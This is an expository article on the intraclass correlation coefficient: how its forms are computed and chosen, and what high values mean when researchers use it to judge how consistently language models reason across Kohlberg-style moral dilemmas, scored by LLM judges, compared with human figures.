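# Intraclass correlation as a measure of how consistently language models judge moral dilemmas, and how it compares with human figures

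## Moral dilemmas, stage scores and the question of consistency

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), usually between 0 and 1, is the share of variance in a set of scores that comes from differences between the things scored. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check how reliable several raters' scores are. If four doctors grade the same X-rays, a coefficient near 1 means that the grades depend almost entirely on the X-ray rather than the doctor. Some researchers apply the coefficient to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model a series of moral dilemmas, score the reasoning in each answer, and use the coefficient to judge whether the model reasons similarly from one dilemma to the next. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported values above 0.90 for all 13 models they tested and took them as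 a sign of rigidity. The meaning of such a value depends on how researchers pose the dilemmas, how they score the answers, and which kind of consistency they have in mind.

### The dilemma and the two parts of an answer

A moral dilemma test consists of a short story in which every option conflicts with some moral consideration. The respondent says what the person in the story should do, and why. The best-known example comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began interviewing children and adolescents about moral problems for his 1958 doctoral dissertation. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reprints it. A woman is near death from cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist will neither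 lower the price nor wait for the rest of the money, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The respondent is asked whether Heinz should have done that.

The verdict is the action the respondent chooses (Heinz should steal the drug, or he should not), and the justification is the reasoning the respondent gives for it. Kohlberg had little interest in the verdict. His interviewers went on to ask whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him, then presented further dilemmas to get a good sample of the person's thinking.

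A verdict on Heinz's theft does not show the reasoning behind it. A young child may say that Heinz did wrong because stealing is against the law and people who steal get punished. An adult may also say that he did wrong, but because society would fall apart if everyone broke the law for a good cause. Children can also reach opposite verdicts from the same concern with punishment. Crain gives the example of a child who approves of the theft because Heinz asked first and took nothing big, so nobody will punish him.

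Researchers who test language models adopted the dilemma format but paid more attention to verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 33 also asked the model for a justification, a practice that became more common from 2023 on. *Beyond Verdicts* also points out that whoever wrote the Heinz story had already picked out the morally relevant facts. A test built on such stories can measure how a respondent weighs those facts, but it shows almost nothing about whether the respondent would notice them in a less tidy situation.

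### Kohlberg's stages and the stage score

Kohlberg sorted justifications into six stages at three levels: preconventional (Stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6).

1. Obedience and punishment: an act is wrong because powerful authorities forbid it and punish those who do it.
2. Self-interest and exchange: each person may pursue his or her own interests, and fairness means returning favours.
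3. Good relationships: a good person has good motives and lives up to what family and community expect, as a loving husband does.
4. Social order: laws and duties keep society working, so even a well-meant theft is hard to condone.
5. Social contract and individual rights: laws are agreements that people can change by democratic means, and some rights, such as the right to life, come before them.
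6. Universal principles: justice demands equal respect for everyone concerned, which a person can test by imagining himself in the place of the druggist, of Heinz and of the wife.

A stage score is the number from 1 to 6 that places a justification in this scheme. Kohlberg relied on trained people to assign it, but studies of language models often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. In the pipeline that Kasat and colleagues describe, the judge receives one response and an instruction to classify it by Kohlberg's framework. It returns a stage, a confidence score and a short explanation. For borderline responses, the pipeline also records a secondary stage.

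The instructions for this kind of scoring can be very brief. Under the rubric in *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models in the role of teachers, the rater reads the dilemma, the model's reasoning and its answer, then picks the stage that fits best. The rubric describes each stage in about a line; for Stage 1 the sample justification is "I did it because I'd get in trouble otherwise." Another method avoids scoring free text. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) used a questionnaire that psychologists had developed from Kohlberg's scheme as a written alternative to his interview.

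Describing each stage in one line leaves much to the judge's discretion, and Kohlberg had warned against scoring by vocabulary. Crain explains that people at Stage 4 also speak of a right to life, but they base it on the authority of their religion or society. People at Stage 5 have tried to work out what any society ought to value. An interviewer can ask another question to tell the two apart, but an LLM judge that sees a single written response may well give a 5 to a text that merely contains the right phrases. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may simply recognise the rhetoric of the higher stages, because the judges went through the same general kind of training as the models under test, in which developers reward answers that people approve of. The researchers leave a check against human scorers to future work.

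### A contested scheme, used as a scale

Psychologists and philosophers have disputed Kohlberg's theory for half a century. His core sample was 72 boys from Chicago, and his colleague Carol Gilligan argued that the stages reflect a male preoccupation with rules and rights and undervalue an ethics of care. Others object that he built the scheme on Western philosophy and then applied it to cultures with a different moral outlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* adds that if people first give a verdict and then their reasons, the interview tests how well they can defend a judgment and cannot distinguish a justification from a self-deceiving rationalization. The same entry also reports, however, that a reanalysis of Kohlberg's original long-running study confirmed most of its findings, as did some twenty years of research with a different instrument.

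Researchers can measure consistency without settling this dispute. Kasat and colleagues call the framework "methodological scaffolding", and calculating the coefficient requires only that it serve as a scale for scoring texts. The choice of scale does affect what the scores can show, however. Crain notes that the stages seem to differ qualitatively, with no single quantity that increases from one to the next, but averaging stage scores or calculating their variance treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 5 to 6.

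The other problem is at the top of the scale. Kohlberg stopped assigning Stage 6, partly because he and other researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned at that stage, and partly because he had concluded that his dilemmas could not separate Stage 6 from Stage 5. His later manual scored every postconventional answer as Stage 5. An LLM judge that gives a model a 5 on one dilemma and a 6 on another may therefore be scoring a difference that dilemmas of this type cannot reveal.

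### Four things called consistency

Suppose a model says that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property. There are at least four ways to ask whether the model is consistent.

Consistency under repetition is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when it is sent exactly the same prompt again. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a second run (one generation of an answer to an unchanged prompt) may produce a different justification or even a different verdict.

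Researchers can also change the wording of a dilemma without changing the moral problem, for instance by calling the druggist a pharmacist or by listing "should not steal" before "should steal". A respondent who attends to the problem should give the same answer to both versions. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 45 deal in some way with how the phrasing of a scenario affects the response.

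One can also give the model a different dilemma, such as one about a broken promise or a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, and compare the stage scores. If the score stays the same across dilemmas, the model shows cross-dilemma consistency, which Kasat and colleagues set out to measure with the ICC.

Finally, one can check whether the parts of a single answer agree. A response that ranks life above property and then concludes that Heinz should not steal the drug is internally inconsistent. Even a response whose parts agree can mislead, because the stated reasons may have played no part in producing the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their corpus that investigated whether a model's justifications were the actual basis for its verdicts.

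A model can be consistent in one of these respects but not in another. It could give the same answer word for word on every run of the Heinz prompt, then drop to Stage 3 when the story is about a promise. But variation between runs makes it harder to compare dilemmas. If a model's stage score changes by a full point between two runs of the same prompt, a one-point difference between two dilemmas could be due to chance alone.

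### Why sameness across dilemmas is ambiguous

When a dilemma is repeated or reworded, it is fairly clear that the answer should stay the same, because the moral problem has not changed. A constant stage score across different dilemmas is harder to interpret. It may mean that the respondent applies a settled principle to each case, or that the answers don't depend on what the case is about.

Kohlberg's theory supports the charitable reading. He held that a stage is a "structured whole", a general pattern of thought that shows up across many kinds of issue. In Crain's examples, children at Stage 1 appeal to obedience both when discussing Heinz and when explaining why people should keep promises, while children at Stage 2 look in both cases for what they might get in return. One young man at Stage 5 argued that Heinz should save even a stranger, because valuing life consistently means valuing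 any life. Kohlberg also expected behaviour to become more consistent at the higher stages, where people rely on more stable and general standards. On this view, a respondent who scores 5 on every dilemma reasons as the theory predicts a mature person would. Snoswell and colleagues also count consistency among the marks of a reasonable agent, but they mean consistency across morally similar situations, and researchers usually choose dilemmas that differ from one another.

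Kasat and colleagues interpret this sameness in the opposite way. They argue that genuine reasoning would respond to whether a problem concerns harm, property or loyalty, and that a system that gives identical outputs for different inputs is not reasoning about the inputs at all. That argument would be strong if the outputs were identical, but a stage score reduces a whole response to one of six numbers. An answer about a dying woman's claim to a drug and an answer about a patient's right to hear a diagnosis can both score 5 even if they share almost no sentences and one supports breaking a rule while the other supports keeping it. Equal scores show only that the judge put the answers in the same category. Showing that the model's response did not depend on the details of the case would require other evidence, such as a response that stays the same when a morally important detail changes.

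### Variance and reliability

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of the squared distances between each number and the mean. Every score reflects partly the thing scored and partly measurement error, such as a judge's lapse or passing whim. A set of scores is reliable to the extent that differences between the things scored account for the variance. In the following invented example, two judges give stage scores to three justifications.

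| Justification | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

The six scores average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 14. Differences between the row averages for A, B and C account for 13 of this total, and disagreement between the judges within a row accounts for the other 1. About 93% of the spread therefore comes from differences between the justifications, so a researcher could learn most of the same information from either judge alone. The ICC estimates this kind of share, with corrections for the size of the table.

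Suppose instead that the three justifications resembled one another and drew scores of 5 and 5, 5 and 6, and 6 and 5. The judges still disagree by one point on two justifications, as before. But the rows now barely differ, so the total variation falls to about 1.33, and the share due to differences between the justifications drops from 93% to 25%. Scores that are nearly all the same can therefore yield a low coefficient, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a high coefficient as a measure of sameness.

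High reliability does not make a score correct, either. A bathroom scale that always reads half a kilogram too high is perfectly reliable, and two judges who are equally impressed by lofty language can agree on every response while overrating the same ones.

When researchers use the ICC to study consistency across dilemmas, the table's columns represent dilemmas instead of judges. A high value then means that scores vary little between dilemmas compared with how much they vary between models. To establish that a coefficient above 0.90 is a sign of rigidity, researchers would have to show that the models' reasoning stays the same even when a dilemma calls for different reasoning. Kasat and colleagues put the human figure "well below 0.60", but establishing that it is really lower requires a coefficient calculated from the same kind of table, with people in place of the models.

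## Computing ICC(2,1) and choosing among its forms

The 93% in the example with two judges was a share of the spread in six particular scores. Chance disagreement inflates such a share, because it makes the row averages differ even when the justifications are equally good. An ICC corrects for this and estimates the share for the wider population from which the targets (the things scored, one per row) came. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, described six forms of the ICC and warned that they can give quite different results on the same data. ICC(2,1) best suits cross-dilemma consistency because it treats differences between the raters' average scores as error. When dilemmas take the place of raters in the columns, a dilemma that raises every model's stage score produces such a difference, which should count against the claim that scores stay the same.

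### From scores to mean squares

The example that Shrout and Fleiss used has become the standard one. Four judges each rate the same six targets.

| Target | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
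| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The judges use the scale very differently, with Judge 1 averaging 7.67 and Judge 2 averaging 2.50. But they largely agree on the order of the targets. All four give target 5 their highest mark, though Judge 3 gives target 3 the same mark, and all four place target 2 last or next to last.

The two-way model splits each score into parts that correspond to these two observations:

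score = grand mean + target effect + rater effect + residual

The grand mean is the average of all scores in the population. The target effect is how far a target's true score lies above or below that mean, and the rater effect is a rater's general leniency or severity. The residual combines random error with interaction, which is a rater's particular reaction to a particular target, as when a usually lenient judge scores one candidate harshly. One score in each cell of the table is not enough to separate the two.

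Judge 4 gave target 2 a score of 2. The grand mean is 5.29, target 2 averages 2.29 below it, and Judge 4 averages 1.38 above it, so the model's estimate for this score is 4.38. The actual score is lower, which leaves a residual of −2.38.

A mean square summarises the size of one kind of effect across the whole table. For the targets, the squared distances of the six row means from the grand mean, added up and multiplied by the number of raters, *k* = 4, give 56.21. Dividing by one less than the number of targets, *n* = 6, gives the mean square between targets, BMS. The mean square between raters, JMS (the J is for judges), comes from the column means in the same way. The residual mean square, EMS, comes from squaring and adding the 24 residuals.

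| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Divisor | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 56.21 | *n* − 1 = 5 | BMS = 11.24 |
| Raters | 97.46 | *k* − 1 = 3 | JMS = 32.49 |
| Residual | 15.29 | (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) = 15 | EMS = 1.02 |

### From mean squares to the coefficient

Mean squares are not yet variances of the effects. Row means differ partly because the targets differ and partly because residuals don't cancel out over four scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, spell out what each mean square estimates: BMS estimates *k* times the target variance plus the residual variance, JMS estimates *n* times the rater variance plus the residual variance, and EMS estimates the residual variance alone. Solving for the three variances gives:

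- target variance = (BMS − EMS)/*k* = (11.24 − 1.02)/4 = 2.555
- rater variance = (JMS − EMS)/*n* = (32.49 − 1.02)/6 = 5.245
- residual variance = EMS = 1.02

The three variance components add up to 8.82. ICC(2,1) is the target variance divided by this total, 2.555/8.82, or 0.29. Rater variance, which comes from some judges giving higher ratings overall than others, makes up 59% of the total, and the residual makes up 12%.

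The usual formula is the same ratio with top and bottom multiplied by *k*, so that one can insert the mean squares directly:

ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)EMS + *k*(JMS − EMS)/*n*)

The numerator is the variation between targets after subtracting what the residuals alone would produce. In the denominator, BMS + (*k* − 1)EMS covers the target and residual variance, and the last term adds the rater variance. With the 1979 figures:

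ICC(2,1) = 10.22 / (11.24 + 3.06 + 20.98) = 10.22 / 35.28 = 0.29

Leaving out the last term gives ICC(3,1), the consistency form, which ignores differences between rater means:

ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)EMS) = 10.22 / 14.30 = 0.71

"Consistency", in the narrow statistical sense used here, means that the raters keep the targets in the same order and at the same distances from one another, even if some raters score higher overall than others. Subtracting two points from every one of Judge 2's ratings would not change ICC(3,1).

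Because these are estimates, they can be negative even though a true share of variance cannot. This happens whenever EMS exceeds BMS. For the three nearly identical justifications in the previous section, BMS is 0.17 and EMS is 0.50, so both formulas give a negative number.

### Why one table yields anything from 0.17 to 0.91

Shrout and Fleiss calculated four more coefficients from the same ratings and got 0.17, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. The results differ because the researcher counts different things as error each time. Three decisions determine which form applies.

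One has to decide first between a one-way and a two-way analysis, and this depends on who rated what. Suppose that every target had its own set of four judges, 24 people in all. Nobody could then tell a severe judge from a poor target's bad luck, because no judge would have scored a second target. The analysis can only compare variation between rows with variation within rows. The within-target mean square, WMS, pools the rater and residual sums of squares, (97.46 + 15.29)/18 = 6.26, and the one-way coefficient is

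ICC(1,1) = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)WMS) = 4.98 / 30.02 = 0.17

The one-way formula is wrong when the same four judges give all the ratings, and Shrout and Fleiss warn that it will on average understate the reliability. Liljequist and colleagues show algebraically that when raters differ in level, the formula subtracts 1/*k* of the rater variance (here a quarter) from both the numerator and the denominator. The result estimates neither agreement nor consistency. In the example, the subtraction changes 2.555/8.82 to about 1.24/7.51.

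In a two-way analysis, whether differences between rater means matter depends on how the researcher will use the scores. Suppose that after the reliability study each rater scores a separate group of patients. If the researcher analyses all the ratings together, a patient's score depends partly on who rated them, so the variance between raters counts as error and ICC(2,1) applies. If the researcher analyses each rater's patients separately and then pools the results, differences between rater means don't affect the outcome and ICC(3,1) is enough.

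The remaining choice is whether later work will rely on one rater's score or on the average of several. The coefficients for averages are higher because much of the error in individual scores cancels out. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, the first number is the type of analysis and the second is the number of scores averaged, so ICC(2,4) is the reliability of the mean of four raters' scores. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) introduced the other common notation, which uses A for absolute agreement and C for consistency.

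| 1979 name | 1996 name | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)WMS) | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)EMS + *k*(JMS − EMS)/*n*) | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1)EMS) | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,4) | ICC(*k*) | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,4) | ICC(A,*k*) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/*n*) | 0.62 |
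| ICC(3,4) | ICC(C,*k*) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 0.91 |

The four two-way forms compare the same target variance, 2.555, with different amounts of error. For ICC(2,1) the error is the full rater and residual variance, 6.265, while for ICC(3,4) it is a quarter of the residual variance, or 0.255. A paper that reports "an ICC of 0.91" without naming the form could be describing a table in which any single judge's score is a poor guide to the target. Shrout and Fleiss complained in 1979 that researchers often failed to say which form they had used. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a guide for health researchers, still found that many published coefficients came with too little detail.

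### Single scores and averages

The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two halves of the table. Averaging *m* independent scores of a target leaves the target variance as it is and divides the error variance by *m*. If *r* is the reliability of one score, the reliability of the average is therefore

*r*(*m*) = *m* × *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

For ICC(2,1) and four judges, this is 4 × 0.29 / (1 + 3 × 0.29), which gives the 0.62 in the table. The same calculation converts 0.17 to 0.44 and 0.71 to 0.91. Under the 1979 model, using it for the consistency form also requires assuming that raters and targets do not interact. ICC(3,*k*) equals Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists routinely report for questionnaires.

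Researchers planning a study can solve the formula for the number of judges they need. To reach a reliability of at least 0.75 with judges like those in the example, they need to average the ratings of eight judges for absolute agreement, or two if consistency is enough. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate itself, which requires more judges.

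An average-score coefficient describes only the average rating. Shrout and Fleiss cite a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The investigator correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of all 30 ratings, but then drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth. The reliability of one observer's rating was below 0.30.

By the same arithmetic, averaging over six moral dilemmas raises a single-score coefficient of 0.60 to 0.90. A model's coefficient above 0.90 should therefore be compared with a human coefficient below 0.60 only if both refer to single scores. The claim that a respondent reasons alike from one dilemma to the next is also about single scores, because averaging over the six dilemmas hides the differences between them.

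### Whether the consistency form measures reliability at all

Researchers disagreed early on about ICC(3,1). J. J. Bartko, who was among the first to publish the formula for ICC(2,1) in 1966, argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate concept of reliability for raters. In his view, if one judge scores every target five points higher than another, the two are not reliable, even though their scores rise and fall together. J. Algina objected in 1978 that generalizability theory, which splits measurement error by its sources, also covers fixed raters, meaning that the study's raters are the only ones of interest. Bartko repeated his position in reply without directly addressing the objection.

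Shrout and Fleiss sided with Algina. They considered a study in which one judge rates everybody and the researcher wants to know how the ratings correlate with another variable, such as income. A severe judge lowers all the ratings by the same amount, which does not change the correlation. Residual error can weaken it, and ICC(3,1) measures the ratings' reliability against that error alone. ICC(2,1) would usually make the ratings look less reliable than they are for this purpose. The example refutes Bartko's blanket ban, but it does not apply when a researcher wants to know whether two raters would give the same score. Shrout and Fleiss themselves recommend ICC(2,1) for that question.

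Their 1979 scheme, however, ties together two separate choices by pairing raters sampled at random from a larger group with agreement, and fixed raters with consistency. McGraw and Wong also allowed the other combinations. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, count ten forms in the later scheme against the original six, but note that ICC(A,1) has the same value under either two-way model. The choice between random and fixed raters affects how far the result generalises, while the choice between agreement (A) and consistency (C) can change the value itself, as the gap between 0.29 and 0.71 shows.

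Qin and colleagues considered patients who fill in the same health questionnaire twice, so the columns of their tables are occasions instead of judges. They recommend ICC(A,1) because the patients' condition should not have changed between the two occasions and researchers want to detect a general shift in scores. Much the same reasoning applies to a table with dilemmas as columns.

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2022), go further and argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. The raters in a study are rarely the whole population of possible raters, and if they were, it would be unclear what the coefficient generalises to. Even the judges of the United States Supreme Court count as a sample, since the membership changes and other candidates exist. The same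 argument applies well to dilemmas, because researchers who test a model on a handful of stories are interested in more than those stories.

Ten Hove and colleagues base the choice between A and C on how the scores will be used. A score's absolute level matters when it has to meet a fixed standard. In one of their examples, raters assess whether clinicians in training are skilled enough at talking with patients about future care. A single rater will judge each clinician in practice, so a severe rater could fail someone whom another would pass, and the right coefficient is ICC(A,1). In another example, researchers rate children's drawings for emotional distance from the teacher and use the average of three ratings to predict the children's behaviour. Only the differences between children matter in that case, so the right coefficient is a consistency coefficient for averages.

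In that example, eight researchers shared the work, and different children had different sets of three raters, so a lenient trio could make one child look closer to the teacher than another. Differences in the raters' average scores can then affect even a comparison of relative positions. Ten Hove and colleagues give a version of the consistency form that adds back part of the rater variance. The less the sets of raters overlap, the closer this version comes to the agreement form. The plain ICC(3,1) formula assumes that every rater scores every item. If a model refuses to answer some dilemmas, a paper should report whether it filled in or dropped the missing ratings.

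Given its purpose, ICC(2,1) is a strong choice for the study of cross-dilemma consistency, because "the stage score stays the same" is a claim about the level of the score. If every model scored 5 on the Heinz dilemma and 3 on a dilemma about a promise, ICC(3,1) would not count the two-point drop, even though it is a clear sign that the dilemma affects the reasoning.

### Reading the gap between the forms

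Liljequist and colleagues question whether researchers need to pick a form in advance. They advise computing all three single-score coefficients from the same table, because a researcher usually hopes that a measurement has no systematic bias but can't be sure before seeing the data. If the three are nearly equal, bias is probably small. If the consistency form is clearly higher than the agreement form, the columns differ in level, and researchers should discard the one-way value and report the other two together.

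Liljequist and colleagues simulated 20 subjects with three measurements each. They kept the standard deviation of the random error at half that of the true differences between subjects and gradually increased the bias. The average ICC(A,1) was 0.78 without bias and fell to 0.50 when the biases varied as much as the subjects did. ICC(C,1) stayed at 0.79 throughout. They therefore interpret ICC(C,1) as an estimate of the agreement one could reach by removing or correcting the bias. They add that it can make measurements seem more reliable than they are if a paper does not label it as a consistency coefficient.

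An F-test using the ratio JMS/EMS helps to tell real bias from chance. The ratio should be near 1 when the raters share the same level. In the clinical data that Liljequist and colleagues reanalysed, the electrical activity of ten people's back muscles was measured on three days. The three coefficients were 0.706, 0.708 and 0.720, and the ratio was only 1.6, so the day of measurement made little difference. In the 1979 ratings, the ratio was about 32.

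The agreement form can be slightly higher than the consistency form. In the invented table of two judges and three justifications, both judges average exactly 4, so JMS is zero, the last term of the ICC(2,1) formula is negative, and the coefficients are 0.90 for agreement and 0.86 for consistency. This order was the more common one in the simulations without bias. A small difference in this direction means only that the columns have similar averages.

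Ten Hove and colleagues warn that a researcher who wants to defend a rating procedure could compute several coefficients and choose the one that makes it look best. Reporting both ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) removes most of that temptation. Ten Hove and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the variance components, from which readers can calculate whichever form they need.

### A large gap in the scoring of AI systems

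In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can stand in for clinical experts in rating replies to people seeking psychological support. They used 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies by language models. Three human experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, including empathy, guidance and safety. For each judge and attribute, the researchers averaged the ratings over all the conversations, excluded the judge's ratings of its own replies, and calculated ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1) against the human experts.

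| Judge and attribute | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) | Judge's mean minus human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, empathy | 0.835 | 0.288 | +0.817 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, empathy | 0.838 | 0.380 | +0.703 |
| o4-mini, guidance | 0.948 | 0.786 | +0.440 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, informativeness | 0.915 | 0.915 | −0.101 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.259 | 0.117 | +0.251 |

GPT-4o ranked the models for empathy much as the experts did, but its scores were on average 0.8 of a point higher on a scale that spans only four points. Its ratings could be of some use for finding the most empathetic model, but not for deciding whether a system meets a required average of 4 before release, because the experts put the average at 3.96 and GPT-4o put it at 4.78. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's mean rating for informativeness was close to the human mean. Both coefficients are low for o4-mini's safety ratings, and subtracting a constant would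 not fix this, because o4-mini and the experts also disagreed on the order.

The high values also reflect averaging. Each row in these tables is a model, and each score is a mean over about a thousand replies, so averaging had removed most of the disagreement about individual replies before the coefficients were computed. Badawi and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between judge and expert scores. For Claude-3.7-Sonnet and informativeness it is 0.829, or a typical difference of about 0.9 of a point. A difference that large is compatible with an agreement of 0.915 between the averages only if it refers to individual replies. The judge could therefore match the experts' overall assessment of a model and still differ considerably from them on any one answer.

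When a single LLM judge scores every model on every dilemma, a constant leniency of, say, 0.8 points changes none of the three mean squares and therefore none of the six coefficients. Leniency affects a coefficient for cross-dilemma consistency only if it varies between dilemmas or models, or if scores reach the top of the scale. To detect a constant leniency, researchers need a second set of scores from people.

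## Deciding what is rated and what does the rating

The ICC formulas refer only to rows and columns, so the researcher decides what goes in each. In a study of moral reasoning, these could be models, dilemmas, prompts, runs or judges. The same scores can give a coefficient of 1 with dilemmas in the rows and 0 with dilemmas in the columns. Whatever the arrangement, a high value means that the rows differ from one another while the scores within each row are similar. A low value is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the scores within rows vary or that the rows are too alike.

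| Rows (targets) | Columns (raters) | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | Dilemmas | The models differ, and each keeps its stage from one dilemma to the next | Stages change with the dilemma, or the models are alike |
| One model's runs or prompts | Dilemmas | The runs or prompts differ, and each gives the same stage on every dilemma | Stages change with the dilemma, or the runs or prompts are alike |
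| One model's dilemmas | Runs | The dilemmas get different stages, and the model repeats itself on each | Answers vary between runs, or the dilemmas get similar stages |
| Answers | LLM judges | The answers differ in stage, and the judges agree on them | The judges disagree, or the answers are alike |

### Several models across dilemmas

Suppose that three models answer three dilemmas and receive these stage scores:

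| Model | Heinz | Promise | Doctor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The mean squares between models and between dilemmas are both 3. The residual is zero because every model goes up by exactly one stage from each dilemma to the next. ICC(3,1) is therefore 3/3 = 1, and ICC(2,1) is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.50. A paper that reported only the consistency form, ICC(3,1), would give these models a perfect value even though every model moves two stages between Heinz and the doctor.

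The 0.50 depends on how much the models differ from each other as well as on how far each one moves. If all three had scored 3, 4 and 5, each would still move two stages, but ICC(2,1) would be 0 because the models would no longer differ. Adding a weak model that scores 2 on everything to a group of strong ones can raise the coefficient even if the others' answers stay the same.

This layout gives a single value for the whole set of models. Kasat and colleagues describe it in an appendix, using ICC(3,1), although their main text refers to coefficients computed for each model. To compute a coefficient for one model, a researcher has to put something else in the rows.

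### One model, with its scores turned both ways

A model might give six dilemmas scores of 3, 4, 5, 6, 4 and 5 in each of three runs.

With dilemmas as targets and runs as raters, the mean square between targets is 3.3 and the other two mean squares are zero, so ICC(2,1) is 3.3/3.3 = 1. If runs are the targets and dilemmas the raters, every row has the same average, so the numerator is 0. The mean square between raters is now 3.3, which adds 6 × 3.3/3 = 6.6 to the denominator, and ICC(2,1) is 0. Both results are correct. The model's stage differs between dilemmas but not between runs, so the ICC is 1 when dilemmas are the targets and 0 when runs are. ICC(3,1) is undefined for the second layout because it omits the rater term, the only nonzero term in the denominator.

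A model that scores 5 on every dilemma in every run is perfectly rigid, but its coefficient is undefined because all its mean squares are zero and the formula gives 0/0 in both layouts. The coefficient also doesn't approach 1 as a model approaches perfect rigidity. If one of the 18 scores is a 6 and the other 17 are 5s, all three mean squares equal 1/18 and ICC(2,1) is exactly 0 in both layouts.

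With dilemmas in the columns, a single model can get a high value only if something makes the rows differ, such as the prompt. If a model scores 4 on every dilemma when asked plainly and 6 on every dilemma when told to answer as a moral philosopher, ICC(2,1) is 1. Its score doesn't change with the dilemma, but the instruction raises its score by two stages. A researcher who called the model "rigid" because of this coefficient would be overlooking the effect of the instruction, which the high value also depends on.

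Runs make worse rows than prompts do. If each run is a separate generation, the numbering is arbitrary, and the second answer about Heinz has no connection with the second answer about the promise. Suppose that a model's three answers to each of two dilemmas score 4, 5 and 6. ICC(2,1) is 1 if the answers are listed in that order for both dilemmas, but reordering the second dilemma's answers as 6, 5 and 4 makes it negative. Runs make sense as rows only if something specific to each run carries over from dilemma to dilemma, for example because the model answers all of them in a single conversation.

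### Questions in the rows: a high value from answers that differ

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, have already proposed the layout with runs in the columns for checking tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web search to carry out a task in several steps. Many such tests report the accuracy of a single run, so a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or luck.

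Mustahsan and colleagues used two sets of questions. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning, calculation or tools, and FRAMES has questions whose answers require information from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times, and one expensive agent attempted each 8 times. An LLM judge marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers then computed ICC(1,1) with questions as targets and attempts as raters. The one-way form suits this design because, as with the runs above, the first attempt at one question has no particular link to the first attempt at another.

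On the full GAIA set, the coefficients for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. For FRAMES, the abstract gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.71, although the detailed results also include 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search. On these benchmarks, a high value means that an agent reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. For moral dilemmas, a high value would mean the opposite of rigidity, because the model would consistently give Stage 3 answers to some dilemmas and Stage 5 answers to others.

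Mustahsan and colleagues treat the coefficient as a measure of an agent's consistency. They acknowledge that a low value can also come from questions that are too similar in difficulty, and their GAIA results show how much this matters. In the following table, the variance within questions (the variation between repeated attempts) can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Agent and GAIA level | Accuracy | ICC(1,1) | Variance between questions | Variance within questions |
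|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |

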